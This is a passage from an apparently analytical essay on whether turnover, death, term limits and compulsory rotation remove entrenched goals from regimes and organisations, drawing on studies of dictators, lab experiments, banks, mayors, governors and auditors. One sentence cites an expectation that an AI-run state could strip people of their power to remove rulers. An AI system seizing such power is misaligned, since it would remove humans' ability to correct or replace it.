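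Other evidence allows a rough check. With a constant risk, an average reign of 12 years means that 8.3 per cent of rulers lose power each year, and an average of 16 years means 6.25 per cent. Ageing would account for the difference, which is a quarter of all exits. Separately, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War have ended the regime. The share is 13 per cent after a death in office and 57 per cent after other exits. If d is the proportion of exits that are deaths, then

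0.13d + 0.57(1 − d) = 0.45

and d is 0.27. The figures cover slightly different periods, and some rulers die of causes other than old age, but the two answers are close. Sandberg's average is probably about right for the rulers of the past.

An average can hide the cases that matter most, though. One commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online essay about dictators who might live indefinitely, cares more about how widely reigns vary. Ending ageing would not have saved Bachir Gemayel, the Lebanese president-elect whose enemies killed him weeks after his election, but it would probably have kept Stalin in power longer. The researcher in the Meduza interview said that leaders who have ruled for 20 years most often leave office by dying.

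Suppose that one dictator in five reaches 20 years in office, and that from then on he has a 5 per cent chance each year of dying and a 3 per cent chance of losing power in some other way. He can expect another 12.5 years in power, or about 33 without ageing. That gain of about 21 years for one dictator in five raises the average for all dictators by roughly four years, which is Sandberg's figure. The average effect can therefore be small even if the effect for the most entrenched rulers is very large.

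Stalin was one of these, so his case helps to separate the two views. At the 6.25 per cent annual risk implied by Sandberg's average, a ruler who did not age would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting another 65 years. At 3 per cent, the chance is about 14 per cent. Caplan's 80 per cent requires a much lower annual risk than either, and it looks too high. Khrushchev had also defeated his early rivals, but his own colleagues removed him only eleven years after Stalin died.

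Ageing may do more to limit dictators' reigns in future. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and to dictators' improved methods of keeping power. If those methods halved the risk from everything except ageing in the constant-risk example, the average reign would be 19 years with ageing and 32 without it, so not ageing would add 13 years instead of four.

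### Death as a brake

By the same rough figures, old age contributes little to the fall of regimes. If it removes about 2.1 per cent of rulers a year, and 13 per cent of those exits end the regime, then it brings down about 0.27 per cent of regimes a year, compared with about 3.6 per cent for other exits. Without ageing, the average autocratic regime would last about 28 years instead of 26, provided that rivals behaved as they do now. They might not, because an heir who expects the ruler to live for ever has more reason to attempt a coup than one who can wait ten years for him to die.

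A ruler's death does more to stop goals that were his own than goals the regime shares. Stalin's terror and Mao's economic policy ended soon after they died, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power long afterward in both countries. Someone living under either man would have gained a great deal from his death, even though the regime remained misaligned.

Caplan and Sandberg may both be right. A change of ruler may be the main source of new ideas in a closed regime, but most such changes do not depend on old age. Colleagues, soldiers and foreign enemies who can remove a ruler before he dies provide more protection than old age does. Sandberg's four years are reassuring only while those people keep that power, and Finnveden and his co-authors expect that an AI-run state could take it from them.

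## Whether new staff bring new goals

A new ruler can change policy by giving an order, but a new clerk or salesman usually begins by copying coworkers. If newcomers copy closely enough, an institution can replace everyone in it and still pursue the same goal. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can replace a whole group in an afternoon.

### A false tradition in a dark room

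A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People disagree about how far, and with nothing in the room to judge by, they rely on one another's estimates. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to start a false tradition. They put one to three accomplices into groups of two to four people and told the accomplices to report movements of 15 or 16 inches. People left to themselves reported about four. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member. The accomplices left first, one at a time, and the replacements continued after they had all gone.

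Newcomers accepted part of the exaggeration and passed some of it on to people who had never met an accomplice. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that traces of the norm lasted about four or five generations after the last accomplice left, after which estimates returned to the usual level. Jacobs and Campbell had thought the groups with the most accomplices might keep the tradition indefinitely, but the number of accomplices made little difference. Estimates fell steeply in every group, partly because each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the longer-standing members.

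In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif attributed the steep fall to the norm itself, which was far from the usual estimate and allowed a spread of only one inch, when people's natural estimates spread over about seven. They repeated the experiment with wider ranges. In some groups, three accomplices gave a single newcomer estimates of 9 to 15 inches, and in others they gave 15 to 21. The groups continued for eight generations after the last accomplice left.

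In the first of these generations, 91 per cent of judgements still fell inside the milder range and 63 per cent inside the more extreme one. By the fourth, the figures were 72 and 5 per cent, and by the eighth they were 27 and 2 per cent. If the longest-serving member always left first, nobody in the fourth generation had sat with an accomplice, so its members, who mostly kept to the milder norm, must have learned it second-hand.

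These results allow a rough estimate of how much of a norm survives turnover. Groups without accomplices settled at about 4.5 inches. The milder norm kept about 89 per cent of its excess over that level from one generation to the next, and the extreme norm kept about 74 per cent. Each generation replaced a quarter of the group, so about 63 per cent of the milder exaggeration and 30 per cent of the extreme one remained after a complete change of membership. These percentages come from only two groups for each norm, all teenage boys with nothing at stake, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

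A goal at work may fade more slowly than either norm. Estimates of how far the light moved had a natural level to return to, and MacNeil and Sherif accept that many real customs have no such level. English spelling, for example, has kept rules that Norman scribes introduced, although people who spell by ear would write most words differently.

In 1971 Karl Weick and Gilfillan tested whether newcomers keep a practice that is no harder than the alternatives. Groups of three had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without talking. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced members one at a time for 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups taught a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one. Those taught an easy procedure kept it to the end, although others would have worked equally well. The experimenters briefed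 every newcomer, which gave the procedures more support than a workplace habit might have. Even so, a practice that harms customers but is comfortable for staff resembles the easy procedures more than it resembles a false estimate of a light's movement.

A clear difference in pay can also keep a practice going as people are replaced, as with commission on large sales. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four choose between word puzzles that paid 10 cents each and puzzles that paid 25 cents but forced a pause. A puzzle took about a minute, so with a three-minute pause the 25-cent puzzles paid about 6 cents a minute, against 10 for the others. The experimenters replaced the longest-serving member every 12 minutes, yet all six groups strongly preferred the 10-cent puzzles by the fourth generation. With a one-minute pause, the 25-cent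 puzzles paid slightly better, and the groups' preferences wavered.

### Why some turnover helps an organisation learn

The American organisation theorist James March made the best-known case for bringing in new people in *Exploration and exploitation* (1991). He distinguishes exploitation, which is improving what an organisation already does, from exploration, which is trying alternatives. Organisations usually favour exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

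He simulated an organisation of 50 people in a world with 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. Every member has a belief about each feature, which may be right, wrong or missing. The organisation also has a code, meaning its stock of rules and accepted truths, which starts out empty. In each period two things happen:

- Members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with it, he adopts its view with probability p₁.
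- The code changes to match its better-informed members, those who are right about more features than it is. If k more of them disagree with the code on a feature than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

With p₂ at 0.5 and three more members disagreeing with the code than agreeing with it, the code has an 87.5 per cent chance of changing. Nobody in the model observes the world directly, so the code can improve only by picking up what some members already believe. As members learn the code, they stop disagreeing with it and have nothing left to teach it. Organisations in the model that train people quickly therefore end up knowing less than those that train them slowly.

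March then let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits with random beliefs. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few of them were right where the code was wrong. When members learned the code quickly, with p₁ at 0.9, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. When they learned it slowly, turnover made the code less accurate, because there was already plenty of disagreement and people left before they had learned much.

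The benefit was larger in a changing world. March gave each feature a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code grew more accurate for a while and then became no better than guesswork, because everyone shared the same outdated beliefs. With a tenth of the members leaving each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* later extended the simulation, and low turnover again helped to offset overly fast training.

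But March's model is about facts. Its code learns from members who are closer to the truth, and a real organisation has to decide who those members are. A bank that measures success by commission would learn from its best sellers. New recruits might bring better ways to sell, which would help the bank pursue the same bad goal more effectively.

March adds that recruits who already think like the organisation would bring much less of this benefit. This is a serious limit, because evidence from South Korea shows that firms tend to hire people like their existing staff. He also notes that individuals do best by staying while others come and go, since they gain from what newcomers teach the organisation. Senior staff therefore have a reason to favour turnover among their colleagues while keeping their own jobs.

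### After a leading scientist dies

William MacAskill's idea that moral progress may need old people to die rests on Max Planck's account of science, which economists have tested. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger when they died. Using software that groups papers by subject matter rather than by citations, the economists identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist had lived. The two sets had followed similar paths before the deaths.

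After a death, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this figure is too uncertain to rely on. Research grants followed the same pattern. The gap between the two groups kept widening for years afterwards.

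The new papers came mostly from scientists in other fields rather than from the dead scientist's rivals in the same field. They drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. Former co-authors could still discourage newcomers after the death, especially if they helped award grants or select papers, or if the field was tight-knit.

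This is good evidence for one part of Planck's claim, that a death can open a field to people the dead person did not train. Earlier research found little support for the other part, that older scientists are slower to accept new theories. Citations also measure influence rather than truth. And a company or ruling party can choose a successor who will carry on as before, whereas a scientific subfield has no board to appoint one.

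### Banks that made the same losses twice

Banks offer a harder test, because they can replace their leaders and still keep their customers, contracts and ways of making money. In *This Time Is the Same* (2012), the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz asked whether American banks had learned from the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debts and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed. They found that banks whose shares did worst in 1998 also tended to do worst in 2007 and 2008. A bank's record in 1998 predicted its later losses about as well as the amount it had borrowed before the later crisis.

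Keeping the same chief executive did not explain the pattern. The banks that did badly both times tended to borrow more, depend more on short-term loans and grow faster. A new chief executive inherits all of these. He can decide to run a safer bank, but profits will probably fall at first, and shareholders may replace him before the next crisis, when the bank would benefit from his caution.

The study is weaker evidence about staff than about leaders, because it does not show how many of the traders and lenders of 1998 were still there nine years later. It also covers only banks that survived until the second crisis. A bank's taste for risk may match what its shareholders want, but it becomes misalignment when depositors or taxpayers bear losses they never agreed to risk. Still, the result counts against expecting new leaders to make a reckless bank more cautious.

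### What departing staff take with them

Turnover also does harm that March's model only partly captures, because people who leave may know things that nobody wrote down. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008) followed 268 shops of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, shops that lost more staff had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The damage was concentrated in shops whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures. Where managers enforced the procedures strictly, higher turnover did no measurable harm.

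This fits the view of Levitt and March (1988) that organisations learn by turning experience into routines, which can outlast the people who had the experience. But the better an organisation protects itself against disruption from turnover, the less turnover can change it, including by removing bad goals. A strict manual that lets a chain keep its good service when staff leave would also let it keep a dishonest sales script.

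Safety knowledge is particularly easy to lose, as the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England shows. The works engineer left early in 1974, and the company had not replaced him when one of the plant's six reactors cracked that March. No one left on the site was qualified to handle an unusual mechanical engineering problem. The staff removed the cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe, sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. They did not work out how a bent pipe between two flexible joints would behave under pressure. The pipe gave way on 1 June, and the explosion killed 28 people.

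A prompt replacement might have spotted the danger, so the case partly shows the effect of leaving a post vacant. But it also shows why turnover affects some goals more than others. Everyone at Flixborough could see that the plant was losing production, so the pressure to restore it didn't depend on any one person, while the understanding needed to make a safe repair had depended largely on one man.

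### Speed, training and origins

The earlier calculation about a firm whose staff all cheat assumed that recruits learn nothing from their colleagues. The experiments show that they usually learn something, and a small change to the sum allows for it. Suppose that a share r of the staff leaves each year, and that recruits take on a share w of whatever bad practice they find. If recruits would otherwise behave well and existing staff do not change, the practice loses this share of its strength each year:

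r × (1 − w)

If a tenth of the staff leave each year and recruits absorb none of the practice, it halves in under seven years. If recruits absorb 90 per cent of it, halving takes 69 years. Doubling the departure rate shortens that to about 34 years, still longer than most careers. Firms and regulators would therefore often gain more by changing how newcomers learn than by hiring more of them.

The speed of turnover matters more when it changes who teaches the newcomers. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" MacNeil and Sherif recount that old soldiers at first taught the custom to wartime conscripts with some success. Within about a year of fighting, only a few veterans still used it. Newcomers by then far outnumbered the people who could teach them, and the custom had no counterpart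 in civilian life. If the army had taken in the same number of recruits over thirty years, the custom might well have lasted.

How experienced members pass on a practice also matters. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, pairs of players had to settle on one of two options, each of which favoured a different player. Stable conventions formed when each pair left spoken or written advice for the next, but behaviour kept fluctuating when the next pair saw only a record of past choices and payments. The sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the moving-light test but told people that they belonged to an organisation, and they passed on the false estimate much more faithfully. Staff in ordinary workplaces train their successors and know who employs them, so habits probably last better in a firm than they did among the strangers in Jacobs and Campbell's dark room.

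Newcomers who have only moved between similar groups may bring little that is new. In a 1955 experiment on interpreting ink blots, groups that exchanged members produced fewer new interpretations than closed groups did, perhaps because people who moved repeated what they had said before. Banks that recruit from competitors and authorities that rotate officials among similar offices may have the same problem. Recruits can also bring an unwanted culture. For example, the thousands of Lehman bankers who joined Barclays arrived together, already trained, and could keep learning from one another.

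New staff are therefore most likely to change an organisation's goal when many arrive at once from places that do not share it, they do not depend on the old staff for training, and the organisation stops rewarding the old practice. A firm that met all these conditions would also lose much of the unwritten knowledge that keeps its customers and workers safe, unless enough experienced people stayed to pass it on.

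## Term limits for office-holders

A term limit removes an office-holder on a fixed date, even if voters, colleagues and staff all want the person to stay. The ancient Greeks and Romans rotated their most important elective offices so that nobody could stay in one for long. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, also included term limits, according to *Effects of Term Limits* (2011). Fowler (2024) reports in *Term Limits*, a guide to the research, that limits now apply to the US president, the governors of 36 states and the legislators of 15.

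Term limits are meant to offset advantages that come with office and have little to do with merit. A mayor who has served twelve years has a familiar name, many people who owe him favours, and a hand in choosing the officials who check his accounts. A limit caps how far he can build up these advantages. But most American incumbents would do well without them. Fowler attributes 64 per cent of incumbents' electoral success to voters' preference for their party, 12 per cent to their other qualities and 24 per cent to holding the office. On those figures, a limit mostly removes people whom voters would have chosen anyway.

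Fowler gives a better argument for limits on legislators. Suppose a corrupt member chairs an important committee and brings a lot of public money to his district. His voters may dislike him and still re-elect him, because a newcomer would bring less. No district gains by removing its own entrenched member first, but every district might gain if a term limit forced all of them out together.

The flaw in term limits is that officials in their last permitted term cannot be re-elected, so they may work less, steal more or follow their own views instead of the voters'.

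### Mayors

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, set out this last-term problem in a simple model. Some mayors are honest and others are corrupt, and voters cannot tell which is which. In each term a corrupt mayor gets a chance to steal an amount r. If he takes it, voters notice the poor results and replace him. If he holds back, he wins a second term, in which he can steal freely. He therefore holds back when

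r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where μ is the average amount he could steal next time, E is the value he puts on being mayor, and δ is the weight he gives to the future.

Suppose r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so that μ is 50, and suppose E is 30 and δ is 0.9. A corrupt mayor in his first term then refuses anything up to 72. If half of all mayors are corrupt, the average mayor steals 12 in a first term and the average re-elected mayor steals 21 in a second. Voters have re-elected everyone whose first term looked clean, and 42 per cent of these are corrupt mayors who held back.

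Brazil provided a good test of term limits. Its mayors could first seek a second consecutive term in 2000. In 2003, the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In the town of Itapetinga, the administration advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

Ferraz and Finan coded audit reports on 476 towns. Corruption affected 7.4 per cent of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors. They estimated that the share was 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors, a difference of about US$55,000 for a typical town.

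Ferraz and Finan found evidence that second-term mayors do not steal more than first-term mayors only because they have had longer to learn how. The gap remained when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had already served as mayors or local legislators. It also remained when they compared towns where the incumbent had narrowly won in 2000 with towns where he had narrowly lost. The best evidence against the learning explanation is that the gap nearly vanished in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, and grew to nine percentage points in towns without local media. Mayors can learn to steal in any of these towns, but they are more likely to get caught where there are local media or a prosecutor.

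The prospect of re-election did not eliminate corruption, though. Auditors found at least one corrupt act in 79 per cent of the towns. The Brazilian figures also do not show how mayors would behave in a third or fourth consecutive term, since the law allowed only two.

In March 1993 Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. A mayor elected just before the reform could therefore serve three terms, while one elected just after it could serve only two. Coviello and Gagliarducci used this difference in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* to separate the effect of time already served from the effect of being unable to run again. They studied 28,058 auctions for public works between 2000 and 2005, and compared mayors who had narrowly won another term with newcomers who had narrowly beaten an incumbent.

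An extra term for a mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11 per cent and made it about 26 per cent more likely that the same firm won repeatedly. An average contract of 540,000 euros cost only about 3,400 euros more, but the works also finished later, which is evidence against the idea that experienced mayors pay extra for better builders. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that mayors and contractors need time to form corrupt relationships.

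A two-term limit therefore prevents the harm found in Italy from growing over a third and fourth term, but causes the harm found in Brazil during the second. The studies cannot show which harm is larger, because the Italian one measures contract prices and the Brazilian one measures misused money. Local media and prosecutors seem to reduce the Brazilian harm even with the limit in place.

### Governors

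American states have had limits on governors for much longer. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, found that between 1950 and 1986 taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only under Democratic governors. When they added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect faded, and they suspected that they had missed some other cause.

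Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, noted that fourteen states raised their limit for governors from one term to two between 1965 and 1992. Most governors who could not run again were earlier in their first term and later in their second, so voters had already judged their performance in office once.

The difference this makes is easier to see with made-up figures. Suppose that half of all candidates are competent. A competent governor who works hard always gets a good result, one who coasts gets it 60 per cent of the time, and an incompetent governor never does. A first-term governor who cannot run again will coast, so the chance of a good result is

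0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent

If a governor can run again, he works hard, and his chance of success rises to 50 per cent. By the second term, voters have removed everyone who failed, so the governor must be competent. He succeeds 60 per cent of the time even if he makes little effort.

Alt and colleagues found both effects in the fourteen states, and they were about the same size. Taxes and spending per person were highest under first-term governors who could not run again. They were 3 to 5 per cent lower under first-term governors who could run again, and lower by a similar amount under second-term governors who could not. Economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points a year higher under first-term governors who could run again than under those who could not. Once states allowed two terms, the greater competence of re-elected governors offset their weaker incentive to work, which would explain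 why the gap that Besley and Case had found disappeared.

This is strong evidence against limiting governors to one term, a rule that only Virginia still had when Alt and colleagues wrote. The evidence against two-term limits is thinner. Most of their comparison of the two systems covered only eleven states. Governors in their last term under a two-term limit faced borrowing costs about 0.12 percentage points higher than those of second-term governors elsewhere who could run again. That is about $1.2 million a year on a debt of $1 billion. The differences in growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

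The model used by Alt and colleagues also leaves out the main reason for term limits, the risk that governors become more corrupt the longer they stay in office. Without limits, a competent governor in their made-up example would win every election and succeed every time. Alt and colleagues accept that limits may curb opportunism, and they do not claim to settle the debate.

*Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* argues for a two-term limit. A governor whose aims differ from the voters' has more reason to hide them if he could win five more elections than if he could win only one. A two-term limit therefore makes him more likely to reveal his aims in his first term, when voters can still remove him. This is probably the best argument for limits as a protection against lasting misalignment, because hidden goals are the hardest to remove. The argument depends on voters recognising his aims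 when he reveals them. Data from governors' elections support the main prediction of the paper's model, but they are only indirect evidence that voters do so.

A policy change in the last term can also be an improvement. List and Sturm found that electoral incentives strongly affected governors' environmental policies between 1960 and 2000, because governors used those policies to attract extra votes. An office-holder who no longer needs votes can drop a popular but wasteful programme, or a useful one that he never liked.

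### Where the power goes

Twenty-one states adopted limits for their legislators in the early 1990s, though not all of the limits took effect. For *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that limits had almost no effect on the types of people elected. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank that favours term limits, instead reports that women and Hispanic and Asian-American candidates found it easier to win seats where limits applied.

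Carey and colleagues found that legislators under term limits paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns, which might include the good of the whole state or their next job. Fowler reports that the same legislators sponsor fewer bills, do less committee work and miss more votes once they can no longer run again.

Moncrief, Niemi and Powell (2004), in *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover*, found that term limits halted a long decline in turnover, but that legislators in states with limits switched chambers more often. Instead of leaving, a member who reaches the limit in the lower house can run for the senate and keep his allies.

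Critics of term limits predicted that power would shift to people who don't face them. New legislators often learn how budgeting works from a committee clerk or an official who has handled twenty budgets. Survey evidence mostly supports the critics. Carey and colleagues found that governors and state agencies gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs lost it. In an earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell identified legislative staff as possible gainers too. The Cato Institute denies that limits strengthened agencies, staff or interest groups, but it has a stake in the answer. The surveys also have a weakness, since they measure only legislators' impressions of who has power.

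The effect of term limits on lobbyists is less clear. Strickland and Crosson argue that lobbyists depend on long relationships with lawmakers, and found that term limits are associated with fewer lobbyists who serve several clients at once. *America's Crowded Statehouses* lists term limits among the causes of a marked rise since the late 1980s in the number of lobbyists each interest group hires. Both could be right, because a lobbyist whose contacts leave every few years is worth less to each client, and a client may need more lobbyists. The groups that can afford several would then cope best.

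A party can keep power even when its presidents obey term limits, as happened in Mexico. Every Mexican president since 1934 has left after a single six-year term. Yet one party, eventually called the Institutional Revolutionary Party, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, and for most of that time the outgoing president in effect chose the next candidate. Policy did change between presidents, sometimes sharply. Lázaro Cárdenas distributed land to peasants on a large scale in the 1930s, and Miguel Alemán favoured business a decade later. But voters had little real chance to remove the party.

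But a term limit does not always favour those who stay. In Italy, Coviello and Gagliarducci found that newly elected mayors were more likely to replace the official who supervised the auctions. A long-serving official gains little from a mayor's departure if the next mayor can replace him. So the effect of a limit probably depends on whether newcomers can replace the people around the office. Legislators often cannot, since the governor's agencies do not answer to them as a town's staff answer to its mayor. Similarly, a rule that retired AI models on a fixed date would not limit the developer that trains the next one.

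### Presidents who try to stay

Presidents have more means of escaping a limit than mayors do, because they can often change the constitution that contains it. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and four co-authors examined presidents around the world since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay longer. None of them simply ignored the constitution. Most sought an amendment, and others found a way around the text:

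- Some adopt a new constitution and argue that it resets the count. Alassane Ouattara had served two terms in Côte d'Ivoire, which adopted a new constitution in 2016. He won a third term in 2020 and a fourth in October 2025, although the limit on paper was still two.
- Some ask judges to reinterpret the limit. Bolivia's constitutional court let Evo Morales run again in 2017, although voters had rejected the idea in a referendum the year before.
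- Some install a placeholder. Dmitry Medvedev was Russia's president from 2008 to 2012 while Vladimir Putin served as prime minister, and Putin then returned.
- Some delay the election. Joseph Kabila's last term in the Democratic Republic of Congo ended in December 2016, but he stayed until January 2019.

Presidents often combine these methods. In 2021 the party of Nayib Bukele, El Salvador's president, used its majority in the legislature to replace the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit and lengthened the term from five years to six.

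Togo's parliament adopted a constitution in 2024 that made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave its powers to a president of the council of ministers, who can serve indefinitely. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president since his father died in 2005 after 38 years in power, took the new post in May 2025. In Armenia, Serzh Sargsyan also tried to stay in power by moving to another office in 2018. After ten years as president he became prime minister under a constitution that had strengthened that office, but street protests forced him to resign within a week.

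A leader can also lengthen the term itself. In February 2026 Zimbabwe's cabinet backed a bill that would extend presidential terms from five years to seven, keeping Emmerson Mnangagwa in office until 2030 instead of 2028. His supporters could say he was still serving only two terms.

### Who enforces a limit

Armenia and Togo suggest that a term limit holds only if someone outside the office can enforce it. Versteeg and her co-authors found that when attempts to overstay failed, it was usually because of widespread public resistance, and that courts seldom stopped them. In Burkina Faso, crowds set fire to the parliament in October 2014, on the day it was due to vote on letting Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled after 27 years in power. In Senegal, the constitutional council allowed Abdoulaye Wade to seek a third term in 2012, but voters defeated him.

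Courts can still enforce term limits if they do not depend on the president. In 2010 Colombia's constitutional court blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, and he accepted the ruling although he was very popular. The Central African Republic's court had similar legal powers on paper, but the country's president could get rid of its judges. It resisted at first, annulling a decree in 2022 that set up a committee to draft a new constitution, but the government then removed the court's president, Danièle Darlan. A referendum in 2023 abolished the term limit, and Faustin-Archange Touadéra won a third term in the election of December 2025.

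Members of a president's own party can also enforce term limits. Nigeria's senate rejected an amendment in 2006 that would have allowed Olusegun Obasanjo a third term, even though his party held most of the seats. Ambitious colleagues have an interest in a limit because none of them can have the job until the president leaves it. This probably helps explain why Mexico's limit lasted so well in a system with few other checks on its presidents.

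Not every departure takes a fight, since about two-thirds of the presidents in the survey by Versteeg and her co-authors left without trying to stay. Some presumably accepted the rule and others expected to fail, but their departures look the same from outside. The United States relied for 143 years on a custom that George Washington began by retiring after two terms. Parties and voters helped uphold it. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880 but lost his party's nomination, and voters rejected Theodore Roosevelt in 1912. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom in 1940 with the voters' consent, and the states ratified a formal limit in 1951. Changing that limit needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Donald Trump said in March 2025 that he was not joking about a third term, but conceded that October that the constitution did not allow him to run.

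Even an enforced limit does not end the pursuit of a leader's goals if his successor shares them. Rafael Correa left office in Ecuador in 2017, when a limit applied to him, and backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, to succeed him. Moreno broke with him within months and in 2018 held a referendum that barred Correa from returning to the presidency. Medvedev, by contrast, gave Putin his office back. Correa and Putin had each chosen a successor they trusted, so the limit changed Ecuador's direction largely because Correa had misjudged Moreno.

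## Compulsory rotation of auditors, officials and bank staff

Compulsory rotation ends a working relationship without ending anyone's career. An auditor stays at her firm but hands a client to a colleague, and a customs officer moves to another port. The two sides may have learned to do each other favours, or one of them may have stopped noticing a problem. The successor also inherits the files. Checking the accounts is a new auditor's job, whereas a new mayor has a whole town to run and may never look at his predecessor's contracts.

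### Auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, although the company pays the fee. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron, an American energy company, since the 1980s. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 203 requires the lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work to leave it after five years. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission ruled that neither could return for another five years. It also required other partners in regular contact with the client's management to leave after seven years and stay away for two. Under the profession's earlier rule, only the lead partner had to leave, after seven years, and could return two years later.

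The SEC wanted a "fresh look" at each client's accounts but worried about losing auditors who understood them. It first proposed rotating nearly every partner on the audit team, until one commenter calculated that this would mean replacing 181 partners in 88 countries for a single multinational client. The final rule covers far fewer people, and the audit firm may keep the same client indefinitely.

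The European Union also requires companies to change audit firms. Under its Regulation 537/2014, one firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer for at most ten years and must then wait four years before returning. National governments may extend the ten years to 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints two firms jointly. Key partners must leave the audit after seven years. Years served by any firm the auditor has absorbed count towards the firm's limit, so a merger does not reset it.

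The largest American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found little benefit from changing partners. It used confidential data from the US audit regulator for 2008 to 2014 and covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed with a client, and it did not clearly improve when a new partner arrived. New partners worked more hours for lower fees, but both effects reversed over time. The firms also prepared for a change by having the next partner shadow the current one.

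Similar audit quality before and after a change of partner is weaker evidence against rotation than it seems, because every partner in the sample worked under the rule. If a partner audits carefully in her fourth year because a colleague will take over the audit in the sixth, the rule has worked, but quality looks the same before and after the change. The data also cannot show how she would have audited in her fifteenth year without the rule.

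Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) found that American companies misstated their accounts about as often after a partner rotation as before it, but discovered and announced more past errors. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used normally private data on the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Partners required more corrections in their last year before a compulsory change, and their successors required more in their first. New partners therefore seem to find errors, and departing partners seem to correct more of them before they hand over.

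An earlier version of the American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), reports that switches of audit firm disrupted audits more than compulsory partner rotations did and were more likely to affect quality. But American companies choose when to switch firms, and some switch because they have quarrelled with their auditor, so this is only a rough guide to compulsory switches. In the Netherlands, where firm rotation is compulsory, errors were more likely in the first year under a new firm, though many Dutch auditors came to support the rule.

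Experts disagreed about firm rotation before Europe adopted it. In Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011), Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor, estimated that a new partner needs two to three years to get up to speed and a new firm perhaps a year more, and he thought changing firms added no significant benefit. Steven Bainbridge, a law professor, replied that changing the partner leaves "the institutional relationship" in place. Bainbridge has the stronger argument where the firm wants to keep a client for its fees, because the new partner has the same reason as the old one to overlook a problem.

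Europe's record may not soon show how compulsory rotation affects audit quality, because the same reform also banned some of the other services that auditors sold to their clients and capped the fees for the rest (IFAC, *Closing keynote speech*, 2025). The newest work, a 2026 seminar paper called *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, examines whether compulsory switching gave smaller audit firms more opportunity or favoured the big ones, which can spend more on winning clients.

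American rules may loosen. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the SEC plans to ease the audit rules introduced after Enron, and that accounting firms are trying to protect the fees they earn from those rules. The five-year limit on the two senior partners should be harder to remove than the limits the SEC added, because it is in the Act itself.

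### Officials and bribes

A firm that bribes an official for a contract cannot sue if she takes the money and awards the contract to someone else. Both sides therefore rely on the prospect of dealing with each other again, which rotation makes much less likely.

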